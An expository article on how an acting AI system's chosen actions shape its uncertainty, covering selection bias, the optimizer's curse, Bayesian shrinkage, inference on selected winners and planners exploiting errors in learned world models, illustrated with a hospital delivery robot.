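# When an AI system's uncertainty depends on its own chosen actions

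## Three ways an action can change what a system is uncertain about

Uncertainty quantification is the part of statistics and machine learning that studies how far a prediction can be relied on. Much of the field grew up around systems that only predict, such as an image classifier that labels a photograph "cat" with 90% confidence and has no effect on which photograph comes next. When a system also acts, as a robot does when it picks a route or a chatbot agent does when it books a flight, its choice determines which of its predictions matter and what data it will have later. Sometimes the choice also changes how other people behave.

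Writers on the subject often conflate these three effects, so this section calls them selection, information and response, and illustrates them all with one example. A hospital robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to a ward. It can take a corridor it has driven thousands of times, a lift it has never used, or a short cut through a waiting room, where people notice the robot and react to it.

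### The vocabulary

A policy is the rule, possibly random, that a system uses to pick an action in each situation. "Take the route with the shortest predicted time" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin to choose between the corridor and the lift. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, writes a policy as π(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o. The predicted times come from the system's learned model, a fitted predictor of an action's outcome or value. The robot's model might take the route and the hour as inputs and return a probability of arriving on time.

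Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome that remains however much data the system has. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler, where each reading is a little off no matter how many you take. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the system's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. A classifier trained on 100 dog pictures and one cat picture does badly on cats, and more cat pictures would help. The robot's uncertainty about whether a cleaning trolley will block the corridor is aleatoric, while its uncertainty about the lift is epistemic.

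A posterior is the probability distribution a system holds after taking its data into account. If the robot starts with even odds that the lift is good and then has a quick ride, its posterior probability that the lift is good should be above one half.

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 90% of the trips to which it assigns a 90% chance of arriving on time should arrive on time. A calibrated model can still be useless. Simeone points out that a predictor that ignores its input and always returns the overall base rate is perfectly calibrated, but a robot using it would have no reason to prefer one route to another.

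The usual summary measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes how to calculate it. Forecasts are sorted into bins by the probability the model stated, and each bin's average stated probability is compared with how often the predicted outcome occurred. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

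ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |observed frequency in Bₘ − mean stated probability in Bₘ|

Suppose 900 of 1,000 forecasts of 90% come true, and 270 of 500 forecasts of 60% come true, which is 54%. The gaps are 0 and 0.06, so the ECE is (500 / 1,500) × 0.06 = 0.02. The result depends on the choice of bins. Simeone adds that no choice both averages out the sampling noise and keeps enough resolution to locate the errors.

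The corresponding measure for intervals and sets is coverage, which is how often they contain the true outcome. If "3 to 6 minutes" contains the true time on 90 of 100 trips, the coverage is 90%. This is an average over trips, so it doesn't guarantee 90% coverage in every situation. The interval could still fail half the time on one route.

### Selection

Suppose that before release the engineers send the robot on 1,000 test trips, 950 by corridor and 50 by lift, and use the results only to check the learned model, not to train it. The model contains nothing specific to lifts and gives every trip a 90% chance of arriving on time. In the test, 874 corridor trips (92%) and 26 lift trips (52%) arrive on time. The total is 900 in 1,000, so the model is perfectly calibrated on the test trips and its ECE is zero. The engineers then install a policy that always takes the lift. The model still predicts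 a 90% chance of arriving on time, but the observed rate for the lift is 52%, even though neither the model nor the lift has changed.

In selection, the choice of action determines which of the model's predictions matters, and the model predicts the outcomes of some actions better than others. This can happen even if the system learns nothing and the world does not react. It can therefore occur in Simeone's basic setting, where an agent acts once and cannot modify its environment. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in an online advertising system, where later stages filter the candidates that an earlier stage has scored. It concludes that calibration is a property of a score together with the population it is applied to.

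Statisticians call the change in the robot's trips covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. For a system that acts, the input includes the action. Lift trips rose from 5% of the total to 100%, while the lift's punctuality did not change. The density ratio measures the size of such a change by dividing an input's probability under the new distribution by its probability under the old one. Here it is 1.00 / 0.05 = 20 for the lift and zero for the corridor.

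*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) describes the standard correction, importance weighting, which counts each old case in proportion to its density ratio. Weighting the 26 punctual lift trips by 20 and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct figure of 52%. But this estimate rests on only 50 trips, so its standard error is about seven percentage points, compared with about one for the pooled figure. If the engineers had never tried the lift, there would be no lift trips to weight. Much of the existing work on the method also assumes that the ratio has an upper bound or is known exactly, and neither is guaranteed when an agent goes straight for something new.

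How much selection harms calibration depends on how the policy chooses. A policy that kept the same mix of routes as the test trips would also keep their calibration. One that always chooses the option with the highest estimate tends to choose overestimated options, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

### Information

When the robot takes the corridor, it records one more travel time for the corridor but gets no data about the lift. The action determines what data the system collects, and therefore how uncertain it is later.

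*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) contains a small mathematical construction that closely matches the robot's situation. It has two regions, and all the training data come from one of them, where outcomes are coin flips. Outcomes in the other region depend on a hidden fact, and the coin flips carry no information about it. Suppose the hidden fact is whether the lift is good or bad, at even odds, and that a good lift gives a quick ride 90% of the time and a bad one 10%.

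The first ride then has a one-half chance of being quick, which amounts to one bit of uncertainty. Someone who knew which kind of lift it was would still face 0.47 bits, so that part is aleatoric and the other 0.53 bits are epistemic. Ten thousand corridor trips do not change the epistemic part, provided corridor times carry no information about the lift's quality. A single ride, quick or slow, raises the posterior probability of one kind of lift to 90% and cuts the epistemic part to 0.21 bits.

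Young concludes that "more data would reduce it" is an incomplete description of uncertainty unless it specifies which data. The robot's uncertainty about the lift is epistemic because some data would reduce it, but the corridor policy will never collect those data. A policy that occasionally takes the lift is better, but it reduces the uncertainty slowly. If each trip has a one in a thousand chance of using the lift, there is still about a 50% chance after 700 trips that the robot has never ridden it. Young shows that, in general, the number of observations required is inversely proportional to the share that comes from the informative region.

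Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic can depend on whether an agent can ask questions. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, discuss a chatbot that receives an ambiguous request. If it must answer at once, the ambiguity is irreducible and looks aleatoric. If it can ask what the user meant, the same ambiguity is reducible and looks epistemic. They also show that common measures of epistemic uncertainty disagree. A robot that has narrowed things down to "good lift" or "bad lift" has high epistemic uncertainty if one measures how much the remaining hypotheses disagree, as the 0.53 bits do, but low epistemic uncertainty if one counts how many remain. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) keeps the two terms but ties them to a stated resource, so that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to that resource. For an agent, it seems natural to include its available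 actions in that resource.

Some actions mostly gather information, while others mostly commit the agent to a course of action. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight-booking agent that can ask about dates and budget, which reduces its uncertainty, or finalise the reservation, which makes a mistake more serious. The robot, by contrast, can find out about the lift only by riding it with the medicines on board. Control engineers say an action has a dual effect when it influences both the state of the system and the controller's later uncertainty.

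### Response

On the robot's first day in the waiting room, people step aside and the trip takes two minutes. A month later, the robot is coming through every ten minutes, children have learned that it stops if they stand in front of it, and the trip takes six minutes. The two-minute figure was accurate when the engineers measured it, but repeatedly sending the robot through made it wrong.

Response means that the action changes how the world or other people behave. Often the policy behind the action causes the change, since one trip through the room would have taught the children little. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on predictions that alter what they predict. One of its examples is a navigation system that sends everyone leaving a concert down the fastest road, which then jams. Another is a bank that charges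 more interest to customers with a high predicted risk of default. The extra interest makes default more likely, so the true risk ends up above the forecast.

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) contrasts performative reinforcement learning with the ordinary kind, which trains policies by trial and reward and assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed while the policy changes. In the performative version, each policy π has its own transition probabilities and rewards. Similarly, the waiting room has a different travel time for each way of using it. Response is therefore not covariate shift, because the relation between input and outcome has changed. Reweighting the first day's trips would only give a more careful estimate of a travel time that no longer applies.

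Operations researchers, who plan things like supply networks, independently identified two of these three ways, response and information. They call uncertainty endogenous when decisions affect it, and *Solving decision problems with endogenous uncertainty and conditional information revelation* (2023) reports the usual division into decision-dependent probabilities and decision-dependent information structure. *Network Flexibility Design Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (2026) likewise distinguishes decisions that alter the distribution itself (response) from decisions that determine when the uncertainty resolves (information). Neither category covers selection, probably because such planning problems tend to take the probabilities as given, whereas a learned model's probabilities are better for some actions than for others.

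*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that the environment can leave the range of the training data without the policy picking anything unusual. For example, the hospital might lay carpet in the corridor. To tell the three dependences apart, one can start by freezing the learned model and clearing the building of people. Any uncertainty that still varies with the choice of route is then due to selection. Retraining the model after each trip adds the effect of information, and letting people back in adds the effect of response.

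### Drift, and two questions about it

An agent that consults a model to choose its actions may end up in situations where the model predicts worst. The simplest baseline for checking this is the share of available actions that the model predicts poorly. An agent drifts if it chooses those actions more often than that share.

In each situation x, write down the set A(x) of available actions and mark the subset U(x) whose outcomes the model predicts with an error above some threshold fixed in advance. Then compare how often the policy picks a marked action with the fraction of actions that carry a mark, and average over situations:

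drift = average over x of [ π(U(x) | x) − |U(x)| / |A(x)| ]

A positive value means drift, and a negative value means avoidance. If the lift is the only marked route of the three, a system that picks routes at random would take the lift on about 100 of 300 trips, with a standard deviation of 8. Clearly, then, 150 lift rides would indicate drift and 20 would indicate avoidance.

The definition has some weaknesses. The errors have to come from real outcomes, including trials of actions the policy would not have picked. The model's own stated uncertainty is a poor substitute, since the survey *World Models* (2026) observes that a single neural network tends to be overconfident on inputs unlike its training data. The result also depends on how many options there are. Adding a second untested lift beside the first raises the lifts' share of the options from one third to one half, so 130 lift rides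 in 300 would count as avoidance instead of drift. Where actions vary continuously, like a steering angle, one has to choose a reference distribution instead of counting options. A route with large random delays also gets a mark even if the robot has nothing left to learn about it, so aleatoric and epistemic cases are worth reporting separately.

Drift can also occur without error or harm. For example, a robot that favours the lift because the lift really is quicker drifts by this definition.

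We can now ask two questions more precisely. Do agents drift toward actions whose consequences their models cannot predict? And is good calibration on typical inputs any evidence of good calibration on the inputs an agent selects for itself? The robot's test trips show that calibration can fail to carry over to selected inputs, but they don't show how often this happens in real systems.

Drift may depend on the decision rule as much as on the model. Suppose the robot expects 4 minutes by corridor, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 4.5 minutes by lift, with a standard deviation of 2 that reflects its own ignorance. If it minimizes expected time, it takes the corridor. An optimistic rule raises an action's estimated value in proportion to the uncertainty about it. With a bonus of one standard deviation, the corridor scores 3.8 minutes and the lift 2.5, so the robot takes the lift until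 experience corrects the estimate. A pessimistic rule lowers the value in the same proportion. The scores become 4.2 and 6.5, so the robot stays in the corridor and never learns how long the lift takes.

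## Why choosing the best-looking action favours overestimated ones

A robot that always takes the route with the best estimate tends to choose overestimated routes. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in a 2006 paper and named it the optimizer's curse. The overestimated routes are often the ones the robot knows least about, so it tends to favour poorly known routes even though it neither rewards nor penalises uncertainty.

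### The result and its proof

Smith and Winkler considered a decision maker with several options. Option i has a true value μᵢ, which an analyst with unlimited time and money would find, and an estimate Vᵢ, which might come from a $50,000 consulting study. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that Vᵢ would average μᵢ over many repetitions of the study. The decision maker picks the option w with the highest estimate. The expected disappointment is the average of V_w − μ_w, and it is positive whenever errors can change which option has the highest estimate.

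Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a proof that fits on one line. Write b for the option that is truly best. Then

V_w − μ_w ≥ V_w − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than w. The right-hand side averages zero, since b's estimate is unbiased and b is the best option regardless of the estimates. So the left-hand side averages zero or more. We can't use the same argument to show that w's error averages zero, because the errors help determine which option is w.

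The two inequalities correspond to two different losses. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) study A/B tests, the randomized trials in which companies compare versions of a product. They distinguish the selective winner's curse, which is the winner's estimate minus its own true value, from the global winner's curse, which is the winner's estimate minus the best option's true value. The selective curse exceeds the global one by the regret, the value lost by not picking the best option.

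Disappointment is easy to confuse with regret. Smith and Winkler's paper included a table for three options with evenly spaced true values. For a spacing of one standard deviation of the estimation error, it gave an expected disappointment of 0.22 standard deviations. Their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised this to 0.54 and attributed the old figure to a simulation error. The old figure results from subtracting the best option's true value, instead of the chosen option's, from the chosen option's estimate. The missing 0.32 is the expected regret. The curse therefore fades more slowly than the original table suggested as the options move apart.

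### More options and larger errors

When all the options are equally good, the highest estimate is the one with the largest positive error. In Smith and Winkler's calculations with independent, normally distributed errors, the chosen option is overestimated by an average of 0.56 standard deviations when there are two options, 0.85 when there are three and 1.54 when there are ten. For 30 options the average is about two, according to a textbook passage quoted in the online essay *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. The overestimate grows because each extra option adds another chance of a large positive error, but it grows more slowly as the number of options increases.

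Larger errors matter for two reasons. They stretch every overestimate, and they also give luck a bigger part in deciding the winner. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula that covers both. If true values have standard deviation τ and errors have standard deviation σ, it can be written as

average overestimate of the winner = m × σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

where m is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are options. Take ten options, so that m is 1.54, and let τ be 0.5. With errors of 0.1 the winner is overestimated by 0.03, and with errors of 1 by 1.38. A tenfold increase in error has multiplied the bias by about 46.

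Errors that all the options share do much less damage. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen option's estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors are always the same, it is too high only half the time, and there is no bias on average. A robot whose clock runs slow may underestimate how long every route takes, but the clock doesn't make it prefer one route to another.

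The important case for drift is when some estimates are more accurate than others. Arbuzov imagines ten bidders for an item worth the same to all of them. One bidder knows the exact value, and the other nine make independent errors that are as likely to be high as low. The bidder who knows the value wins only if all nine others underestimate it, which happens about once in 512 auctions. Ranking options by their raw estimates can thus work strongly against an option because its estimate is accurate.

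### Ten routes, one of them poorly known

Suppose the hospital robot has ten routes, and a route's value is the number of minutes it saves compared with an average route. The true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The robot has driven nine routes often and estimates their values with an error of standard deviation 0.1. It has hardly tried the tenth, so its error there has standard deviation 1. All ten estimates are unbiased.

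The spread of the raw estimates combines the spread of the true values with that of the errors. It is √(0.25 + 0.01) = 0.51 for a well-known route and √(0.25 + 1) = 1.12 for the poorly known one. The highest estimate among nine well-known routes averages about 0.76. The poorly known route's estimate exceeds 0.76 about 25% of the time, and allowing for variation in the highest of the nine raises its chance of being chosen to 26%. The robot therefore chooses the poorly known route more often than its 10% share of the options would suggest.

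Nearly all the overestimation comes from the one route the robot barely knows. When the robot picks that route, it looks worth about 1.35 minutes on average but is worth only about 0.27. The best-looking of the other nine routes is worth about 0.63 on those occasions. When the robot picks a well-known route, the overestimate is only about 0.03 minutes.

The remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed is Bayesian. Before comparing the options, one combines each estimate with a prior, the distribution of true values one would expect without that estimate. The result is a posterior mean, the average true value given the data. For normal distributions with a prior mean of zero, the calculation is a simple shrinkage:

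posterior mean = estimate × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

For the well-known routes the factor is 0.25 / 0.26 = 0.96, so their estimates hardly change. For the poorly known route it is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, so an estimate of 1.35 shrinks to 0.27, which is what the route was worth.

When the robot ranks routes by posterior mean, it picks the poorly known route only about 2% of the time. That route's scores now have a spread of 0.22, against 0.49 for the others, so it wins mainly when the other nine all happen to be poor. The robot now avoids the route it used to drift towards, and the average true value of its chosen route rises from about 0.64 to 0.73.

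The robot passes over the poorly known route because it has too little evidence to rate that route far above average. This is not pessimism, since a posterior mean contains no penalty for uncertainty. But because the robot seldom takes the route, it will seldom learn whether the route is good, and uncertainty bonuses address this problem.

Suppose the robot wrongly treats every error as 0.1. It then multiplies all ten estimates by 0.96, which leaves their order unchanged, so the figure goes back to 26%. The robot has followed the Bayesian procedure exactly, but it expects about 1.30 minutes from the poorly known route and still gets 0.27.

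### Many options

With only two routes, one well known and one not, there is no drift, because by symmetry each has the higher estimate half the time. This is true of both raw estimates and posterior means. Drift occurs only when the choice is selective enough to pick from the tail of the distribution, and adding options makes it more selective.

If one route in ten is poorly known, ranking by raw estimates becomes more likely to pick a poorly known route as the total number of routes grows. It does so about three quarters of the time with 100 routes and more than 99% of the time with 1,000. A poorly known route has a 3.7% chance of an estimate above 2, compared with about 0.004% for a well-known one. Well-known routes are nine times as numerous, but each is more than 800 times less likely to have an estimate that high, so most estimates above 2 belong to poorly known routes.

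Ranking by posterior means has the opposite effect. A well-known route has a posterior mean above 1 about 2% of the time, while a poorly known one does so about four times in a million. With 100 routes, the robot would pick a poorly known one less than once in a thousand choices. As the number of options grows, ranking by posterior means almost never picks a poorly known action, while the other ranking almost always does, even though both use the same data.

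*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) proves the general version in a model of hiring and college admission. Two groups of candidates have the same distribution of true quality, but the selector's estimates are noisier for one group. If the selector accepts fewer than half of a large pool, ranking by raw estimates accepts a larger fraction of the noisier group than of the other group, and ranking by posterior means accepts a smaller one. If the selector accepts more than half, both results reverse. An agent that picks one action from many selects far fewer than half of its options.

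Their main theorem shows that, for selectors who don't know how large the errors are, accepting the same fraction of each group always gives better average quality than ranking everyone by raw estimates. This rule gives lower average quality than the Bayesian choice, but selectors only need to know which group each candidate belongs to. An agent using it would need to know which actions are unfamiliar, but not how wrong it is about them.

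### Whether a Bayesian agent needs a correction

One could object that the curse is a problem only for people who use the wrong kind of estimate. An unbiased estimate is right on average across many possible data sets, with the true value held fixed. But a decision maker has one data set and doesn't know the true value, and the posterior mean is right on average in that position. The data also determine which action has the highest posterior mean, so choosing that action adds no bias.

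This also answers the objection, from a reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, that the adjusted figures are just new estimates with the same problem. They would have that problem if they were unbiased only in the first sense. Simeone similarly concludes, by different reasoning, that an agent that cares only about its average result and knows how its environment behaves can choose optimally using the posterior alone.

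I think the objection is correct as mathematics.

The guarantee holds only if the prior and the error sizes are right. Ben-Haim asks where these distributions should come from, which is hardest to answer for unfamiliar actions. In the ten-route example, the prior makes up four-fifths of the poorly known route's score and the estimate only one-fifth, so a mistake in the prior affects that route most.

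Suppose the robot assumes the spread of true values is 2 instead of 0.5 but has every error size right. It then multiplies the poorly known route's estimate by 0.8 instead of 0.2 and picks that route about 21% of the time, which brings back most of the drift. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) also warns that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so after selection.

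Data can help with the prior. A hierarchical Bayesian analysis uses the values of many options together to estimate the distribution they come from. Smith and Winkler took this approach, and so did a parallel paper published a year later, as one of its authors recalls in the blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026). Nine well-known routes would give the robot a rough idea of how much routes differ. They would not show whether the tenth comes from the same distribution, and it probably doesn't if the engineers avoided it because it looked bad.

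The error sizes are harder to learn, because estimating them requires comparing predictions with outcomes, and an unfamiliar action has few outcomes. If the robot has everything else right, it drifts only when it estimates the poorly known route's error at below about 0.57, when the true value is 1. At that threshold, all ten scores have the same spread and the robot chooses each route 10% of the time. But a learned model that assigns new inputs the same error as familiar ones would be well below the threshold. Testing calibration on typical routes would not reveal this, as a later section explains.

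### Estimating the value of a selected winner

A system may still need an accurate estimate of an action's value after choosing it. The model used to make the choice is a poor source for that estimate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which every policy has a true value of zero, yet the fitted model assigns a positive value to the policy it selects.

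Ordinary confidence intervals can also fail. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated the selection of a winner and found that a standard 90% interval contained the true value 89% of the time when the candidates clearly differed, but less than 1% of the time when there were no differences between them.

Average coverage across all winners can also hide the worst cases. In another simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, one candidate is truly best and the rest are equal. Bonferroni intervals, which are widened to allow for the number of candidates, covered the winner's value 98% of the time overall. When the wrong candidate won, they covered its value only 81% of the time, and standard intervals never covered it. Neufeld and colleagues therefore argue for conditional coverage, which requires the interval to be reliable for whichever candidate was selected.

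The simplest way to get an unbiased estimate of the chosen action's value is to choose with one part of the data and evaluate with the rest, but this leaves less data for choosing. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) use all the data for both. They derive the distribution of the winning action's estimate given that it won, and use it to construct confidence intervals and median-unbiased estimates, which are as likely to be too high as too low. Conditional intervals like these can be extremely wide when the runner-up's estimate is close to the winner's.

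Two recent methods add a little randomness to the choice:

- Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, pick winners at random, with probabilities that rise steeply with their scores. Because the probabilities are known exactly, the analysis can correct for them. The user sets how much selection quality to give up. In their first example the method chose almost as well as taking the top scores, while an earlier conditional method's intervals were about six times as long.
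- Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference after selection on randomized p-values*, need only p-values, which measure how surprising the data would be if an option had no effect. In the symmetric version they take the square root of the p-value twice and multiply one copy, chosen by coin flip, by a random number between 0 and 1. If there is no effect and the original p-value is uniformly distributed, the two results are independent, so one can serve for selection and the other for testing.

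Shrinkage is also used in practice. In the 2026 version of their hybrid shrinkage paper, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues at Meta estimate a prior from past experiments but let the amount of shrinkage vary with each experiment's characteristics, to protect against a wrong prior. In simulations and in tests at the company, their method had less bias and better coverage than existing methods.

No single correction is best for every purpose. Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting, which uses different parts of the data in turn to choose and to evaluate, removed bias best when the treatments were similar, while the uncorrected estimate did best when they were far apart. The uncorrected estimate was also best for picking a treatment, since it uses all the data for that task. That last result comes from a model in which outcomes are equally noisy for every treatment. In the ten-route example,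 the errors differ between routes, and ranking by uncorrected estimates adds about 0.09 minutes per trip.

These methods also start from estimates whose error can be calculated, as in a randomized experiment. But no way of splitting the existing data will give the error of a learned model's prediction for a route nobody has driven.

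## Planning inside a learned model that is partly wrong

So far the hospital robot has had one estimate for each whole route. A planner instead predicts where each move will lead, joins these predictions into imagined trips and picks the trip with the best outcome. The robot can then evaluate routes that nobody has driven, but it also relies on many more predictions that could be wrong.

### How a search finds the model's errors

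The engineers first fit a transition model to logged trips. Given an action and a state, such as the robot's position and speed, the model returns a probability for each possible next state. Researchers also call this a world model, and a language model can serve as one, as a later section describes. A search procedure then finds a policy or a sequence of actions that earns a high total reward in the model, and the robot carries it out in the real building.

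Suppose the model is right everywhere except at one glass partition. No logged trip went near the partition, and the model predicts that the robot can drive straight through it. Each plan has ten moves with three choices at each, so there are 59,049 plans. One in a thousand goes through the glass, and the model predicts that these are quicker than all the others. A search that ranks every plan by predicted time will therefore always pick one of them, while engineers who test 500 plans at random have a 61% chance of missing the fault.

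If we treat each plan as one action, the drift is extreme, because badly predicted plans make up 0.1% of the options but 100% of the choices. If the model instead wrongly has a wall across an open doorway, plans through the doorway look slow and the search never picks them. So a planner drifts toward errors that make an action look good and away from errors that make it look bad. More search makes the planner more likely to find a plan that wrongly looks good. A planner that picks the best of five random plans has a 0.5% chance of including one through the glass, while one that draws 1,000 has a 63% chance.

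*Back on Track* (2026) uses planning to correct an existing policy during deployment. Its candidate actions must be varied enough to include a correction, but implausible actions take the model outside its training data and produce errors that the search can exploit. The method therefore draws candidates near the action the existing policy would take, which reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it.

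Model exploitation occurs when a policy improves inside the model but gets worse in reality. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026) trace this use of "exploit" to a 1996 control paper by Jeff Schneider. Kurutach and colleagues (2018) described policies as exploiting regions where the model has little data, and "model exploitation" became the standard phrase after papers by Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) and Janner and colleagues (2019).

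Harmful predictions can look normal. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) examined learned models of 26 Atari games. The researchers used a detector to identify rewards and game endings from pairs of consecutive frames, then replaced imagined pairs with real ones to measure how much each replacement corrected the predicted score. The error was concentrated where the player scored or the game ended, although the imagined frames did not look wrong there.

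### How errors grow with each step

In a multi-step plan, each prediction starts from the one before. If the model misplaces a robot by one centimetre per step, always in the same direction, the predicted position is off by ten centimetres after ten steps. If the error in each step's predicted reward is proportional to the error in position, the total reward error over those ten steps is proportional to 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. For 100 steps the sum is 5,050, so a plan ten times as long has about 92 times the error.

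*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a general bound with this form. If errors neither grow nor shrink between steps and later rewards count in full, the error in predicted total reward grows at most in proportion to

L × (state error per step) × H² + (reward error per step) × H

where H is the number of steps and L is how strongly the predicted reward responds to a change in state.

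The final error depends heavily on the assumption about how errors grow. If each step also increases the existing position error by 10%, the robot is off by 11.6 metres after 50 steps instead of half a metre. If each step shrinks the existing error by 10%, as when the robot keeps steering back to a line on the floor, the error never exceeds ten centimetres.

Shorter plans are more accurate, but they don't always work better. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested a planner that received only the first observation and then relied on its own predicted states. It succeeded in 23% of episodes when it predicted five steps ahead and in 36% when it predicted thirty. Five predicted steps usually ended far from the target, which made it hard to tell good moves from bad ones. Model predictive control, which means observing the real outcome after every move and planning again, raised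 the five-step success rate only to 30%.

### Reversed rankings

A model with errors can still be harmless if it ranks policies correctly, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* builds its definition on ranking. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of policy π in reality and Ĵ(π) for its expected total reward in the learned model. The model is exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

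J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

The main theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy whose action probabilities can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. The set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, is an example. On such a set, every learned model is exploitable unless its ranking of the policies matches their true ranking, or all the policies are equally good in the model or in reality.

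Suppose that the corridor, the lift and the waiting room really take 4, 5 and 6 minutes, and that the model predicts 4, 5 and 5.5. If the robot chooses at random, taking the corridor 45% of the time and the waiting room 55%, it really averages 5.1 minutes, but the model predicts about 4.8. So the model puts the three routes in the right order but wrongly predicts that this mixture is faster on average than always taking the lift.

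The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the policy's value in reality and lowers it in the model, then a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that reality and the model rank in opposite orders. If no such change exists anywhere in the open subset, the two rankings must agree on every policy in it. Keeping only good policies does not rule out reversals, since the theorem also covers the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best. In the example, there is still a reversal among policies that take the corridor at least 90% of the time, though it is only a tenth as large.

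The theorem does not apply to the three fixed routes because they are a finite set. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that finite sets offer some safety when the errors are in the reward function instead of the transitions. Except in a degenerate case, there is always a proxy reward that ranks the options differently from the true reward without reversing any pair, because the two rankings differ only in which options are tied.

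For transition models, there is no general guarantee that a safe model with a different ranking of policies exists. In one counterexample, a task has three policies. Whatever the transitions are, one policy earns the maximum at every step, one earns nothing, and the third falls in between. Every transition model therefore ranks the policies the same way, so none is exploitable, but no safe model with a different ranking exists. This does not show that planning over a finite set of policies is dangerous.

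The theorem for larger sets proves that a misranked pair exists, but not that a given optimizer will find it. In the three-route example, always taking the corridor is the best policy both in the model and in reality, so searching for the best policy does no harm. The theorem also doesn't imply that chosen actions are the least predictable. In the same example, the model's only wrong prediction is about the waiting room, which the robot never enters.

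### The safe horizon

Small reversals may not matter in practice, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also examines how far ahead a planner can look before a reversal larger than some tolerance e becomes possible. In such a reversal, one policy is better by more than e in reality, while the other is better by more than e according to the model.

The answer depends on the model's worst error. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If the lift door really opens 98% of the time and the model predicts 99%, the distance is 0.01. Let d be the largest such distance over all states and actions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and a reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its value, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. No reversal larger than e can occur if the effective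 horizon is at most

H = [(1 + e) + √((1 − e)² + 4e/d)] / 2.

If the robot can earn at most e = 1 in one step, a model error of d = 0.01 gives a safe horizon of H = (2 + √400) / 2 = 11 steps. An error a hundred times smaller, d = 0.0001, gives (2 + √40,000) / 2 = 101 steps, which is only about nine times as long.

A small example shows that the formula cannot be improved in general. The robot earns 1 for every step in which it is still working. At each step it must cross a threshold in one of two ways, one safe and the other with a 1% chance of jamming it permanently, and the model has the two swapped. At an effective horizon of 11, the safe way is worth 11 and the risky way 10, so the model ranks the risky policy higher by 1 when the safe policy is actually better by 1. At an effective horizon of 100, the same 1% error increases both gaps to almost 50.

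Most models have errors that are less harmful than the worst case. For two exploitable pairs of transition models with an effective horizon of 10, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, compared with the formula's upper bounds of 8.79 and 8.52.

The main practical difficulty is that d is a maximum. If the model is certain that the robot can pass through the glass, then d = 1 and the safe horizon is 1 + e, or two steps when e = 1, even if the model is highly accurate on the corridor. Logged trips do not bound the error for an action that nobody has tried, so an agent with many untried actions can seldom use the guarantee.

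*Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the gap between a policy's value in the model and its value in reality using the model's average error instead of its maximum error. The average is taken over the states and actions that the policy visits in reality, then multiplied by a factor that grows roughly with the square of the effective horizon. A policy that stays where the model is accurate therefore has a small gap. An average error measured over a different set of visits limits the policy's average error only if the density ratio between the two sets has an upper bound. With a ratio of 20, as when the robot switched entirely to the lift, the policy's average error could be up to 20 times the measured one.

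### Evidence from simulated control

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) compares predicted with actual returns (total reward per episode) to check whether its planner exploits errors in the learned model. The planner generates five candidate action sequences from a trained policy and adjusts each one to raise its predicted return. It then takes the first action of the best candidate and plans again. On Acrobot Swingup, where a simulated two-link pendulum must swing upright, the gaps between predicted and actual returns were small over three training runs with ten test episodes each.

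Spieler and Behnke suggest that the short planning horizon and constant replanning explain the result. The small amount of search is probably another reason. This version of the planner evaluates its model 75 times per move, against 120,000 times for an older sampling planner in the same comparison, and it starts from actions that a trained policy would take. The result also comes from only one task, and in other experiments longer horizons or more rounds of adjustment sometimes made performance worse.

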